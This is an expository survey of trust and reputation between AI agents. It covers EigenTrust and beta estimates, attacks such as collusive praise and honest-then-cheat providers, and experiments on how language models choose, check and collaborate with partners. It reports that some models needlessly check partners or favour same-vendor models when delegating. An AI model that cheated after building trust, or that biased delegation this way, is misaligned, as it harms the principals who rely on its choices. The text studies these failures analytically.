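Witnesses can themselves rely on reports from other witnesses. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, use this to give every member of a file-sharing network a single trust score. They wanted to stop malicious members from answering requests with fake files.

Each member scores every other member by subtracting the number of bad experiences it has had with them from the number of good ones, and replaces negative scores with zero. It then divides each score by the total, so that its trust adds up to 1. If the planning agent's scores before this replacement are 6 for A, 2 for B and −3 for a third agent, it gives 0.75 of its trust to A, 0.25 to B and none to the third.

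The planning agent has never met C, so it weights A's and B's opinions of C by its trust in each of them. If A gives C 0.4 of its trust and B gives C 0.8, the result is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5. The planning agent could then ask the agents that A and B trust, then the agents those trust, and so on. After enough rounds, every member arrives at the same set of scores regardless of where it started.

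EigenTrust adds a few pre-trusted members, such as the network's founders, and calculates each member's score *tᵢ* by repeating

new *tᵢ* = (1 − *a*) Σ *cⱼᵢ* *tⱼ* + *a* *pᵢ*.

Here *cⱼᵢ* is the share of member *j*'s trust that goes to member *i*, and the sum runs over all members *j*. The number *a* is a small constant, and *pᵢ* is 1 divided by the number of pre-trusted members if *i* is one of them, and zero otherwise. In a simulated network of 1,000 members, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

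These scores can't replace *q* in the rule for checking, because they aren't probabilities of success. They add up to 1, so they tend to shrink as a network grows, even if every member is excellent. Subtracting and then discarding any negative difference also makes a member with a terrible record look the same as a stranger. The planning agent can use EigenTrust to decide whom to try first, but it needs a beta estimate or something similar to decide whether to check the work.

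Always choosing the member with the highest score also concentrates requests on one member. In a simulation with 20 honest members, whichever one got ahead went on to receive nearly every request it could answer. Kamvar and colleagues therefore chose members at random in proportion to their scores, and gave those with a score of zero a 10% chance of selection so that newcomers could prove themselves.

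### False praise

People who rate one another have reasons not to be frank. *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce* (Yu and Singh, 2002) cites research on the auction site eBay which found that almost all ratings were positive and that buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were strongly correlated. The correlation suggests that people returned praise and retaliated against complaints. If A and B rate each other after every joint project, their ratings may be just as uninformative.

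Teacy and colleagues tested the effect of false reports with 20 simulated witnesses and 101 providers, whose true success rates ran from 0 to 1. Lying witnesses reversed their opinions, so a provider with a success rate of 0.9 appeared to have one of 0.1. The researchers compared TRAVOS with a version of Jøsang and Ismail's system that ignores reports far from the average. When half the witnesses lied, both methods did better than assuming 0.5 for every provider. TRAVOS improved as it collected more evidence about each witness, while the other method didn't. When every witness lied, both did worse than assuming 0.5, though TRAVOS was less inaccurate.

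Asking witnesses can therefore be worse than not asking. When half the witnesses lied and there were only 10 earlier interactions per witness, agents that combined reports with their own experience for a time made larger errors than agents that used their own experience alone. The problem disappeared with 20 interactions per witness. An agent gets this protection only by following up reports and seeing how they turn out. Even then, a witness can report truthfully about 20 unimportant partners and lie about an important one.

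EigenTrust has to deal with groups whose members praise only one another. Suppose honest members give 1% of their trust to such a group by mistake. Without pre-trusted members, trust flows into the group and never leaves, so the group ends up with all of it. If *a* is 0.1 and the pre-trusted members are honest, the group's final share is

0.9 × 0.01 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.08.

In Kamvar and colleagues' simulation of such a group, 40% of the members were malicious. About 87% of downloads were fake when members chose sources at random, and about 10% when they used EigenTrust. Much of that 10% came from honest members, who supplied bad files by mistake 5% of the time.

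This protection depends on someone choosing the pre-trusted members well. The founders of a file-sharing network are a natural choice, but there may be no equivalent in an open market where companies' agents compete. Whoever chose the pre-trusted members there would greatly influence which providers got work. EigenTrust also assumes that members who supply good files give honest opinions, but Kamvar and colleagues describe an attack in which some members supply only genuine files and use the reputation they earn to recommend accomplices.

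### Good behaviour until the stakes are high

A dishonest provider can also earn a good reputation before it cheats. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales first. The sale fell through only because the buyer became suspicious just before paying.

The rule for checking makes this strategy more profitable as a record grows. After *n* successes and no failures, the beta estimate of the probability of failure is 1/(*n* + 2), so a perfect check that costs *c* pays for itself only if an uncaught failure would cost more than *c*(*n* + 2). If a check costs 1 and B has completed 40 contracts perfectly, the planning agent won't check any contract where an error would cost less than 42, so B's provider could hide a clause that costs the manufacturer 41.

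One remedy, which Jøsang and Ismail's system allows, is to weight each result by the value of the transaction. Suppose a €10,000 contract has a weight of 1 and a €500 contract has a weight of 0.05. Forty successful €500 contracts then count as only two successes, and B's estimate falls from 0.98 to 0.75. But an honest provider with only small customers needs much longer to qualify for large contracts, and a cheat can still earn trust by completing a few large contracts honestly if the final theft would be valuable enough.

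The planning agent could instead check some summaries at random, however good the record is. If it checks one in ten, and B would lose all future business from the manufacturer if caught, hiding a clause is unprofitable on average when that business is worth more than nine times the gain from hiding it. This assumes that nothing else would expose the omission and that B's provider can't return under a new name. The manufacturer must pay for many checks that find nothing.

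EigenTrust is also vulnerable to partly honest groups. If the group in the earlier calculation did enough good work to attract 10% of honest members' trust instead of 1%, its share of all trust would rise from 8% to 47%. Kamvar and colleagues also found that malicious members who supplied some genuine files got more requests, and so more chances to supply fake ones. They point out that supplying genuine files may be a burden for an attacker.

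Castelfranchi and Falcone's approach has an advantage when incentives change. If the supplier offers B's provider €5,000 to hide a clause, the planning agent should lower its estimate of B's willingness as soon as it learns how much is at stake, whereas a count of B's past successes would stay the same.

### Changing ability

Old results can mislead even when nobody cheats. Suppose A completes 40 contracts perfectly, and its provider then switches it to a cheaper language model that fails every contract. Without any adjustment, the beta estimate doesn't fall below 0.5 until the 41st failure.

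The standard remedy is a forgetting factor, *λ*, between 0 and 1. Before adding each new result, the planning agent multiplies both of its old counts by *λ*. With *λ* = 0.9, the estimate falls below 0.5 after seven failures. Huynh and colleagues also give recent ratings more weight. Teacy and colleagues assume that behaviour stays the same and leave changing behaviour to future work.

But forgetting also discards good evidence. With *λ* = 0.9, the count of successes can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so even a perfect partner's estimate can't rise above 11/12, or about 0.92. The planning agent must therefore keep checking A forever if an uncaught error would cost more than 12 times as much as a check. Forgetting also helps a provider that cheats occasionally, because a failure has only 12% of its original weight after 20 more contracts.

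The right value of *λ* depends on how often partners change, which the planning agent may not know. If A's provider announces that it has replaced the model, the planning agent can do better by starting a new record at once. Without an announcement, it could use fingerprinting to check whether the model has changed, or keep two estimates with different forgetting factors and investigate when they diverge.

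### Tasks unlike past ones

The estimate of 0.75 for A may also be wrong because it mixes different kinds of contract. Suppose A's eight successes were all on contracts of fewer than fifty pages and its two failures were on longer ones. Separate records would give estimates of 9/10 for short contracts and 1/4 for long ones. The planning agent should trust A's summary of an eighty-page contract much less than the combined estimate suggests.

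Teacy and colleagues recommend assessing different obligations separately, and Huynh and colleagues keep separate ratings for aspects such as price, quality and delivery. Each record then contains fewer observations, as with the tables of counts in fictitious play. The estimate of 1/4 is based on two contracts, and its standard deviation is 0.19, the same as for B.

A compromise is to start each new record from the partner's overall performance instead of a uniform prior. The planning agent could begin A's record for long contracts with 1.5 imaginary successes and 0.5 imaginary failures, which give a starting estimate of 0.75. After the two real failures, the estimate would be 1.5/4, or about 0.38. This works well if A's skill at one kind of contract predicts its skill at another, but the estimate will be too high if the two are unrelated.

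If A has never tried the new task, the planning agent cannot tell from a count of past outcomes whether that task is related to the ones A has done. It needs some idea of why A succeeds or fails. If it knows that A loses track in long documents, it can expect trouble with a 200-page lease even if A has never summarised a lease.

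## Do language models choose and rely on the right partners?

A beta estimate uses whatever record a partner has, but the planning agent's choices determine whose record grows. If it always hires A, it never finds out whether B was just unlucky at the start. A language-model agent usually chooses by reading the records and naming a partner, without a formula. In experiments, these choices have ranged from almost perfect to worse than picking at random.

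### Settling on one partner too early

Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, tested partner choice in its simplest form. A language model had to pass on 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to one of two partners. One partner answered correctly with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5, but the model didn't know these probabilities. Before each choice, it saw how many questions each partner had received and how many it had got right. The prompt also included a note that a partner with very few attempts might be underexplored. Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each completed the 50-question task 30 times.

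All three tended to choose the same partner almost every time, which was the better partner in some runs and the worse one in others. GPT-5 experimented somewhat more than the other two, but it also often settled on one partner within a few rounds. Qwen sometimes stayed with a partner that was right 10% of the time when the alternative was right 50% of the time.

An agent can get stuck with the worse of two partners if it tries each one once and from then on picks whichever has the higher success rate so far. There is a 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 chance that the better partner fails its first question and the worse one succeeds. The better partner's observed rate is then zero, and the worse partner's rate can never fall to zero because it already has one success, so the agent never goes back to the better one. The agent corrects an estimate that is too high, since it keeps using that partner and sees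 it fail, but an estimate that is too low can last forever because the agent gets no new evidence about that partner.

Rates of 0.6 and 0.5 are hard to tell apart. Even an agent that tried each partner 25 times would see the worse one do better in about one run in five, and using the worse partner throughout would mean only five fewer correct answers on average. But Qwen also did badly when the rates were 0.6 and 0.4. In half of those runs, it chose the worse partner for most of the last ten questions, compared with the 38% expected from tossing a coin for every question.

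### The upper-confidence-bound rule

The usual remedy is to give every partner a bonus for uncertainty. Under the upper-confidence-bound rule, an agent picks the partner with the highest score

*r*/*n* + *c* √(ln *t* / *n*),

where *n* is how often the agent has used that partner, *r* is how often the partner succeeded, *t* is the total number of delegations so far and *c* sets how much exploration counts. Choi and colleagues used *c* = 1.

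Suppose the lawyer finds an error in one of B's two summaries, so that A has been right on 8 of 10 contracts and B on 1 of 2. With *t* = 12, the scores are

A: 0.80 + √(2.48/10) ≈ 1.30

B: 0.50 + √(2.48/2) ≈ 1.61.

The planning agent therefore tries B, although A has the better record. B scores higher because two contracts are too few to rule out that it is the better partner, not because it probably is. If B gets the next contract wrong, its score drops to 1.26 against A's 1.31, and the agent returns to A. If B gets it right, its score is 1.59 and it gets another contract. Because ln *t* keeps growing, the agent always returns to a neglected partner eventually, but less and less often.

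Every trial of B uses a real contract, so exploring is risky. The planning agent could try B on contracts where an error would do little damage, or have the lawyer check B's first few summaries. Neither precaution helps if B's provider behaves well only while the stakes are low.

When Choi and colleagues put the formula in Qwen's prompt, the share of runs that ended with the worse partner fell from 50% to 23%. When a separate program calculated the scores and Qwen only had to read them, the share fell to zero. So Qwen could use the scores but couldn't reliably calculate them. GPT-5 could presumably have done the arithmetic, and more likely struggled because it didn't adopt a strategy of this kind, even with a reminder in the prompt.

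### Choosing whom to consult in a discussion

The best partner may also change from one question to the next. Choi and colleagues designed Multi-Agent Contextual Exploration (MACE) for groups of agents that discuss a question over several rounds, each consulting one other agent per round. A program, not the language model, makes the choice. It describes each possible partner with a list of nine numbers, *x*. They include how much the partner's last answer differed from the agent's own, how much it differed from everyone else's, and how useful the partner has been before. The program then picks the partner with the highest value of

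*θ* · *x* + *α* √(*x*ᵀ *A*⁻¹ *x*).

The first term predicts how useful the partner will be, with weights *θ* learned from earlier rounds. The matrix *A* records the situations in which the agent has consulted that partner, so the second term is large in unfamiliar situations. The program can therefore try a partner that the agent has consulted often if the agent has never consulted it when the two disagreed. *α* plays the same role as *c*.

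In one test, ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B had to answer questions that required two passages of text. Each copy held one of ten passages, and the useful ones moved to different copies with every question. Copies that chose their own partners mostly kept consulting the same one, and they did worse than copies that chose at random. MACE, a program that learns which partners to choose, did better than both. It kept its lead after it stopped learning, and its learned weights also worked on a different set of questions.

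In another test, GPT-5 discussed difficult science questions with three small models. When it chose which one to consult, it picked Qwen2.5 7B in 294 of 297 rounds. The alternatives were also small, so this may have done little harm to GPT-5's results, though they did improve with MACE.

Choi and colleagues also prove that MACE's expected loss from poor choices over *T* rounds grows no faster than √*T* log *T*, while the loss of an agent that never explores can grow in proportion to *T*. The proof assumes that a partner's usefulness is a fixed weighted sum of the nine numbers, which may not be true of partners that change their answers during a discussion. MACE is also limited in practice because it learns by comparing answers with the correct ones, which the planning agent has only for the contracts that the lawyer has checked.

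### Deciding whether to delegate at all

An agent can often do a task itself instead of relying on a partner. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested whether models would answer a hard question or pass it to a teammate whose record they had seen. Nearly every model passed more questions to better teammates, but some rarely did so even when the teammate's record was perfect. OpenAI's models were too inclined to answer the questions themselves in 15 of 16 tests.

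A pair can beat its better member if the model hands its partner the questions that it would get wrong itself. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved this, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Other models misjudged which questions were hard for them. For example, several were more likely to hand over questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. The newest models tested were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both now more than a year old.

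In *DecisionBench*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied delegation during longer tasks. Eleven models from seven vendors, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did three kinds of task: research questions that needed tools, customer service under a company's rules, and sequences of calls to software functions. At any point, the model in charge could hand part of its task to another model by name. The other model saw only the instructions it was given, not the rest of the task.

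To judge these choices, the researchers sorted the work into seven skills, such as numerical computation and information retrieval. They measured every model's success rate at each skill on a separate fifth of the tasks. A delegation counted as correct if it went to the model with the highest measured rate for the skill needed. Random choice would be correct about 10% of the time.

| What the model in charge could learn about the others | Delegations | Sent to the best model |
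|---|---|---|
| Names only | 339 | 14.2% |
| Measured success rates, on request | 122 | 29.5% |
| Measured success rates, on request and in the prompt | 250 | 20.8% |
| Descriptions by two AI judges, on request and in the prompt | 233 | 15.5% |
| Vendors' claims and public rankings, on request and in the prompt | 227 | 7.5% |

Models chose partners hardly better than chance when given only names, and did worse when given profiles drawn from capability claims and public rankings. Measured success rates helped most when models had to ask for them. Gao and colleagues suggest that models pay more attention to a profile they look up, while a long list in the prompt makes them more likely to pick a familiar name.

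However, the 29.5% is less impressive than it looks, because models that could look up success rates delegated much less often. As a result, about 36 of their delegations went to the best model, compared with about 48 when they knew only names. They may have become better at avoiding bad delegations rather than at finding good partners.

This helps explain why the final results barely changed. On the research questions, models scored 40.7% when they saw only their partners' names and 40.8% when they could request success rates. Gao and colleagues estimate that handing each whole task to the best model for the main skill would have raised scores by 15 to 31 points, depending on the kind of task. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that the model with the highest success rate in a small sample of tasks would do equally well on new ones, and such a model is often partly lucky.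 Much of the gain would come from weak models handing their tasks to stronger ones. MiniMax M2.5 could have gone from 17% to 80% on the research questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, already at 93%, had almost nothing to gain.

### A preference for the same vendor

Some models favoured other models from their own vendor when delegating. A model that delegated at random would choose another model from its vendor in (*k* − 1)/(*N* − 1) of cases, where *k* is the number of models from that vendor and *N* is the total number of models. For a vendor with three of the eleven models, that is 2/10, or 20%. GPT-5.5 chose other OpenAI models 3.65 times as often as expected by chance, although it made only 52 delegations. The ratio was 1.85 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and about 1.5 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic's models showed no preference for their own vendor, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose other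 Google models 0.70 times as often as expected by chance.

A ratio above 1 isn't necessarily a mistake, because the comparison doesn't account for how good a vendor's models are. But if the manufacturer's planning agent runs on a model with such a preference, the agent may pass over a better or cheaper contractor for no reason that appears in anyone's record. Hiding vendors' names and showing only success rates would be a simple test.

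### Identifying a reliable partner from its record

The delegation experiments do not show whether models ignore good evidence or lack it. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities by giving the model a full history of two partners' answers to five earlier questions, then showing it their answers to a new one. One partner was always right and the other always wrong.

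The researchers trained small models on this task, then swapped the partners' behaviour on the final question without changing the history. A model that relied on the history should follow the formerly reliable partner and fail. But when Qwen2.5 3B could read the partners' reasoning, its accuracy on mathematics problems only fell from 86.5% to 81.1%, so it was judging the partners' current answers and largely ignoring the history.

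Qwen also followed its partners into errors that it could often have avoided. When both partners gave a wrong final answer without any reasoning, it was right only 5.4% of the time, compared with 64.9% for a version trained to solve the problems alone.

Zhou and colleagues address this by splitting the task in two. The model first reads only the history, describes how reliable each partner has been and names the best one. It then gets this description, the new question and the partners' new answers. A persuasive new answer can't sway the model's judgment of the record, because the model sees the answer only afterward. On programming problems, splitting the task raised the untrained Qwen's accuracy from 50.0% to 75.7% when the partners gave no reasoning.

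Stronger models picked out the most reliable partner more than 85% of the time without special training. In one test, they had four partners, one of which was always right while the others gave plausible wrong answers. Gemini 3 Pro answered all the science questions correctly, compared with 36 when it saw no history, but there were only 40 questions. With partners of naturally varying ability, the gains were smaller, and Gemini 3 Pro sometimes did worse. These comparisons show that stronger models can use a history, but not whether splitting the task helps them, because the version without the split had no history.

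A model that relies on its partners' records is vulnerable when those records stop predicting how the partners will behave. With the two-step method, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40% when the partners swapped behaviour, which it had no way to foresee. Zhou and colleagues warn against overreliance on partners that later fail or come under an attacker's control.

### Deciding how much to rely

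After the planning agent picks a partner, it must decide whether to accept the work, check it or pay for a safer alternative. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) wrote 324 scenarios, each with three such decisions. The prompt includes how likely a partner is to be good, how often good and bad partners succeed, how partners may change and what everything costs, so each decision has a provably best choice.

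To find it, Chu and Huang work backwards from the last decision. The expected cost of action *a* after history *h* is

*Q*(*h*, *a*) = *C*(*h*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*o* | *h*, *a*) *V*(*h*, *a*, *o*),

where *C* is the expected immediate cost and the sum runs over everything the agent might observe next. *V* is the expected cost of all later decisions if the agent makes them as well as possible. The best action has the lowest *Q*.

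In one scenario, an agent has three jobs to assign: a small job of type X, one of type Y, and a large job of type X. The partner is good at each type with probability 0.7. It succeeds 90% of the time at a type it is good at and 30% of the time otherwise. Failures on the three jobs cost 4, 8 and 12 respectively, and the agent can instead buy a backup that always works for 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5. After the first job, there is a 40% chance that a software change resets the partner's ability at X, making it equally likely to be good or bad at that type.

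If the partner succeeds at the first job, the probability that it is good at X rises to 0.875. Allowing for the software change lowers this to 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.725. The partner would then succeed at the last job with probability 0.735, so delegating that job costs 12 × 0.265 = 3.18 on average, which is less than the backup costs. If the partner fails at the first job, the same steps give an average cost of 5.88, and the agent should buy the backup. The partner's results at Y don't affect the decision about the last job, because the two abilities are independent.

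The three jobs cost an average of 6.63 in total if the agent delegates the first one, and 7.54 if it buys the backup for that job. Most of the difference comes from the first job itself, but about a quarter comes from learning something useful about the last job, which the agent can't do if it buys the backup.

The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model made all three decisions correctly. It also gives results for two smaller groups of scenarios, one where the model should not have checked its partner before starting and one where it should have accepted a worse immediate result to learn.

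| Model | All three decisions correct | Checked needlessly (of 32) | Accepted the cost of learning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 3 |

The first column is a strict measure because it requires all three decisions to be right. A model that gets each decision right 90% of the time, independently, gets all three right only 73% of the time. Scores on individual decisions ran from 81% to 99%. DeepSeek and Qwen also lost marks when the scoring program couldn't read their replies, which ended the scenario.

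### Needless checks and missed lessons

A check is worth buying only if its result could change what the agent does next and that change would save more than the check costs. Together, the models made 108 needless checks. In 61 of these, the agent's best action was the same whatever the check revealed, so the check would have been useless even if it were free. In another case, every model except GPT-5.6 Sol bought a check that cost 0.30 and reduced later losses by only 0.046.

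The same models often missed cheaper ways to learn. In one scenario, an agent could reserve the shipping routes recommended by two advisers or rely on one adviser. Reserving both routes cost slightly less at first (1.837 versus 1.860), but the agent would then learn only that at least one route had worked, not whose advice was good. Relying on one adviser was cheaper over all three decisions (8.68 versus 9.28), but Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 reserved both routes.

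Chu and Huang compared seven pairs of scenarios where the agent could learn about its partner either through ordinary work or by buying an audit. Sonnet 5 bought the audit all seven times when that was best. When it could learn by dividing up the work differently, it never chose correctly. The model evidently responds to an action labelled as a check but doesn't treat delegation as a way to learn about its partner.

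Models also overreacted to evidence. In a scenario about contracts, the best choice was to keep the ordinary contract after the partner succeeded and switch to a contract with a performance payment after the partner failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Sonnet 5 chose the performance payment after a success and an expensive guarantee after a failure. They were right to choose more protection after a failure than after a success, but they paid for too much both times.

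Giving the models the correct probabilities barely helped. GPT-6 Luna corrected four decisions but got three wrong that it had previously got right, and Haiku 4.5 corrected six and got five wrong in the same way. GPT-5.4 gained from knowing the opponent's true belief in hide-and-seek, where a simple rule was enough to act on it. In this task, a model must still combine the probabilities with fees, losses and later decisions. A planning agent would probably gain more from a program that calculated expected costs, as Qwen did from one that calculated exploration scores.

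### Stated trust and trust in behaviour

*Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, by Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, compared what models said about their trust in a partner with how they behaved towards it. The study used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, all old models by late 2026, and paired each with a copy of itself. The researchers tried 24 ways to build trust, such as three rounds of small talk, a friendly conversation written in advance, or a system prompt that described a long collaboration.

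They then measured trust in three ways. The model answered an 18-question scale that psychologists use for close relationships, which covers the partner's dependability and predictability and the model's faith in it. The model also decided how much of $10, $1,000 or $100,000 to invest with the partner. Finally, the partner tried to change the model's mind about disputed questions and about which of two politicians had done more good.

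Methods that raised answers on the scale didn't generally raise investments. The correlation between stated faith and investment of the $1,000 was −0.54, so methods that raised stated faith more tended to raise that investment less. The scale's correlations with investment of the smaller and larger sums were close to zero, between −0.14 and −0.04, and its correlations with persuasion ranged from −0.34 to 0.13. Small talk with the partner made models 16 to 18 percentage points more likely to change their answers to disputed questions, although the arguments were identical.

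The correlations compare methods of building trust, not individual decisions, so they don't show that a model which says it trusts a partner will usually refuse to invest. The behavioural measures are also imperfect, since a small investment may reflect caution about money and a change of mind may reflect a good argument. None of the partners had done anything to earn trust. Still, Buyl and colleagues give good reason not to use a model's statements about trust to predict what it will do.

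Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, found a similar result for trust in people and algorithms. Eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, said they trusted human experts more than algorithms. The models then saw ten predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, and bet on one of the two predictors. One was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the human was more accurate in half of the trials. When the task was predicting students' performance, the models bet on the algorithm 70% of the time, so they often chose it when its record was worse. These models date from 2024 or earlier.

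Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured behaviour in newer models without asking them about trust. Three copies of a model and a fourth agent that Chen controlled had to escape from a room with a four-part password. Each agent knew one part. An agent could pay a coin to check another's part, or volunteer the whole password. A wrong password killed the volunteer, and if nobody volunteered, the game eliminated one agent at random. To separate trust from general caution, Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games.

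When the fourth agent was always right, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks per game without memory to 1.3 with it, and GPT-5.1 went from 2.8 to 0.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also made far fewer checks. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, going from 6.2 to 5.7. Almost all of its deaths came from waiting too long, not from trusting a wrong answer, though the game penalizes hesitation more harshly than most work does. These figures include checks on the whole team, so part of the drop may reflect confidence in the other copies of the model.

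After a failure by the fourth agent, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed more of their checks at it, while the two Claude models checked everyone more. Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the fourth agent after two failures in a row, but only 24% after two failures far apart, even though the second failure was more recent in that case. A beta estimate would treat the two records alike, and a forgetting factor would give more weight to the more recent failure. Chen suggests that models carry a simplified story about a partner from game to game, and that two failures in a row make a clearer story.

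### When an agent has to look for the evidence

GPT-5 often stuck with a poor partner, while GPT-5.6 Sol made almost every decision correctly. Sol is a newer model, but the tasks also differ in how much information they give the agent. Chu and Huang's prompts state the partner's possible types, the probabilities, the costs and what each action will reveal, so the agent has to calculate but doesn't have to discover the rules. Zhou and colleagues provide a history in which every partner answered every question, so the agent has evidence about all of them, including those it never chose. In their clearest test, a single earlier question was enough to identify the reliable partner.

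Choi and colleagues supply accurate counts, but a partner's record grows only when the model chooses that partner. They tell the model in the prompt that a partner with few attempts may be underexplored, but the model has to decide when to try that partner again and when to stop. Chen's game has explicit rules, but no one announces a wrong answer, so the agents have to infer it from a disagreement or a death. DecisionBench gives the agent the least help. The agent has to think of delegating, ask for a profile, and recognise which skill the next step needs, while also doing the task.

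No model took part in all these experiments, so the effects of a model's age and of the task are hard to separate. The best evidence that the task matters comes from Sonnet 5, which bought audits correctly but failed to learn through ordinary work under equally explicit rules. Sol did both correctly, so not all language models share this weakness. But Sol always knew the possible types of partner and what each choice would reveal. None of these experiments tested whether Sol would keep trying two partners if it hadn't been told their success rates.

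## Why do capable agents fail as teammates?

Even after an agent has chosen a good partner, the two may work badly together. If they have different principals, a conflict of interest might be the cause, but agents with the same principal and the same goal also fail. Suppose the manufacturer runs both A and B, and gives A the first forty pages of the contract and B the last forty. Neither gains by hiding anything. But the renewal clause on page 61 uses a term defined on page 12, so A and B have to exchange information, and they can misunderstand each other. For example, A may count the cover as page 1 while B goes by the printed page numbers.

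The robots at the one-lane door also shared a goal, and failed because each misjudged how deeply the other reasoned. Language-model agents often fail too, even though they can talk to each other and the robots couldn't.

### Two halves of a maze

Grounding is the work people in a conversation do to make sure they understand each other. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models do it. Two agents each get a text map of the same six-by-six maze with about half the cells hidden, and together the maps show every cell. The agents can write to each other in any form they like, but both must agree on every move. A game ends when one agent declares it finished or after 50 turns.

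The score is (*a* − *b*)/*a*, where *a* is the length of the shortest path from start to goal and *b* is the distance still to go from the last valid position. A pair that gets stuck two steps from the end of an eight-step path scores 0.75.

Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models. About half solved the mazes almost perfectly when working alone with the full map. About a third did clearly worse when they got the two partial maps instead. When two copies of a model had one partial map each, nearly every model did worse than it had alone.

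| Two copies of | Average score | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Grok 3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1% |

In one game between two copies of Grok 3, one agent gave coordinates with the row first and the other with the column first. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so the agents agreed on both and had no sign that anything was wrong.

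Some of the low scores have other causes. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes split up to explore separately, which the scoring program couldn't handle. The prompt also told agents that the game was timed and to hurry. Agents working alone got the same warning, but it may have hurt pairs more, since describing a map to a partner is the first thing a hurried agent would skip.

### Who speaks first

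o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 as a pair when o3 opened the conversation, but 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In its opening messages, o3 typically set out a coordinate system, described its half of the map and asked for the missing cells. GPT-4.1 mini explained what the symbols meant and little else. In one game that GPT-4.1 mini opened, o3 partly copied its style and planned only a step or so ahead.

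This suggested a remedy that Davidson and colleagues call relay inference, in which the strong model starts the conversation and a copy of the weak model then takes its place. A single opening message from o3 was enough to greatly improve the results of two weak models. o3 had seen only half the map when it wrote that message, so it can't have solved the maze for them. Bringing o3 into a conversation that weak models had already started helped less, and the benefit shrank the longer they had talked.

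Across 53 pairings, those that did more to share and merge their maps scored higher (correlation 0.69). The relay is better evidence that grounding matters, because the researchers changed the opening and left the rest of the conversation to the weak models.

The advantage of letting the stronger model go first may not extend far beyond mazes. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) paired GPT-5 with the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano on 32 tasks. The pair averaged 0.71 when GPT-5 went first and 0.76 when GPT-4.1 nano did. When either of two other strong models replaced GPT-5, the order made almost no difference.

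### The collaboration tax

Sun and colleagues define the collaboration tax as the score of one agent with the whole problem minus the score of two copies of that agent that each have half the information. Their tasks involved spatial reasoning (such as mazes), relations (such as questions about a family tree) or constraints (such as scheduling meetings across time zones). The table gives average scores for 11 models.

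| Tasks | One agent, whole problem | One agent, both partial views | Two agents, one view each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
| Relational | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
| Constraints | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

The middle column shows that most of the loss comes from dividing the two partial descriptions between agents, rather than from having to combine them. On spatial tasks, having to combine them lowered a single agent's performance by 0.049, and dividing them between two agents lowered it by another 0.273, which is 85% of the total loss. The shares for the other two task families were 86% and 80%.

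On average, pairs lost 28% of the solo score. The weakest models lost about half, while GPT-5 fell only from 0.99 to 0.93. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly better in pairs on the constraint tasks. So the loss shrinks as models improve, at least on puzzles of this size, though neither study tested the leading models of late 2026. The loss may return on harder puzzles. When Davidson and colleagues enlarged the maze, several strong pairs scored considerably lower, though the GPT-5 pair did not.

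### Four places where a conversation breaks down

Sun and colleagues sorted the failures into four stages, each with an example.

- **Grounding.** An agent states something that neither view supports. A copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 swapped the rows and columns of its own street map and reported walls that weren't there. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls.
- **Querying.** An agent doesn't ask for what it lacks. Two copies of GPT-4o mini had six clues each to a logic puzzle. They took turns announcing clues, never asked each other for one, and got 1 of 12 answers right.
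- **Integration.** Nobody puts the two views together. One copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro proposed a first move through a maze, the other agreed, and the game ended after four messages and one step.
- **Re-derivation.** Nobody rechecks the answer. Another copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro drew a combined map with a wall in a certain cell, listed that cell as open in its route, and declared the task finished in the same message, so its partner had no chance to object.

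Two-thirds of failed conversations broke down at two or more stages, and 13% at none of the four.

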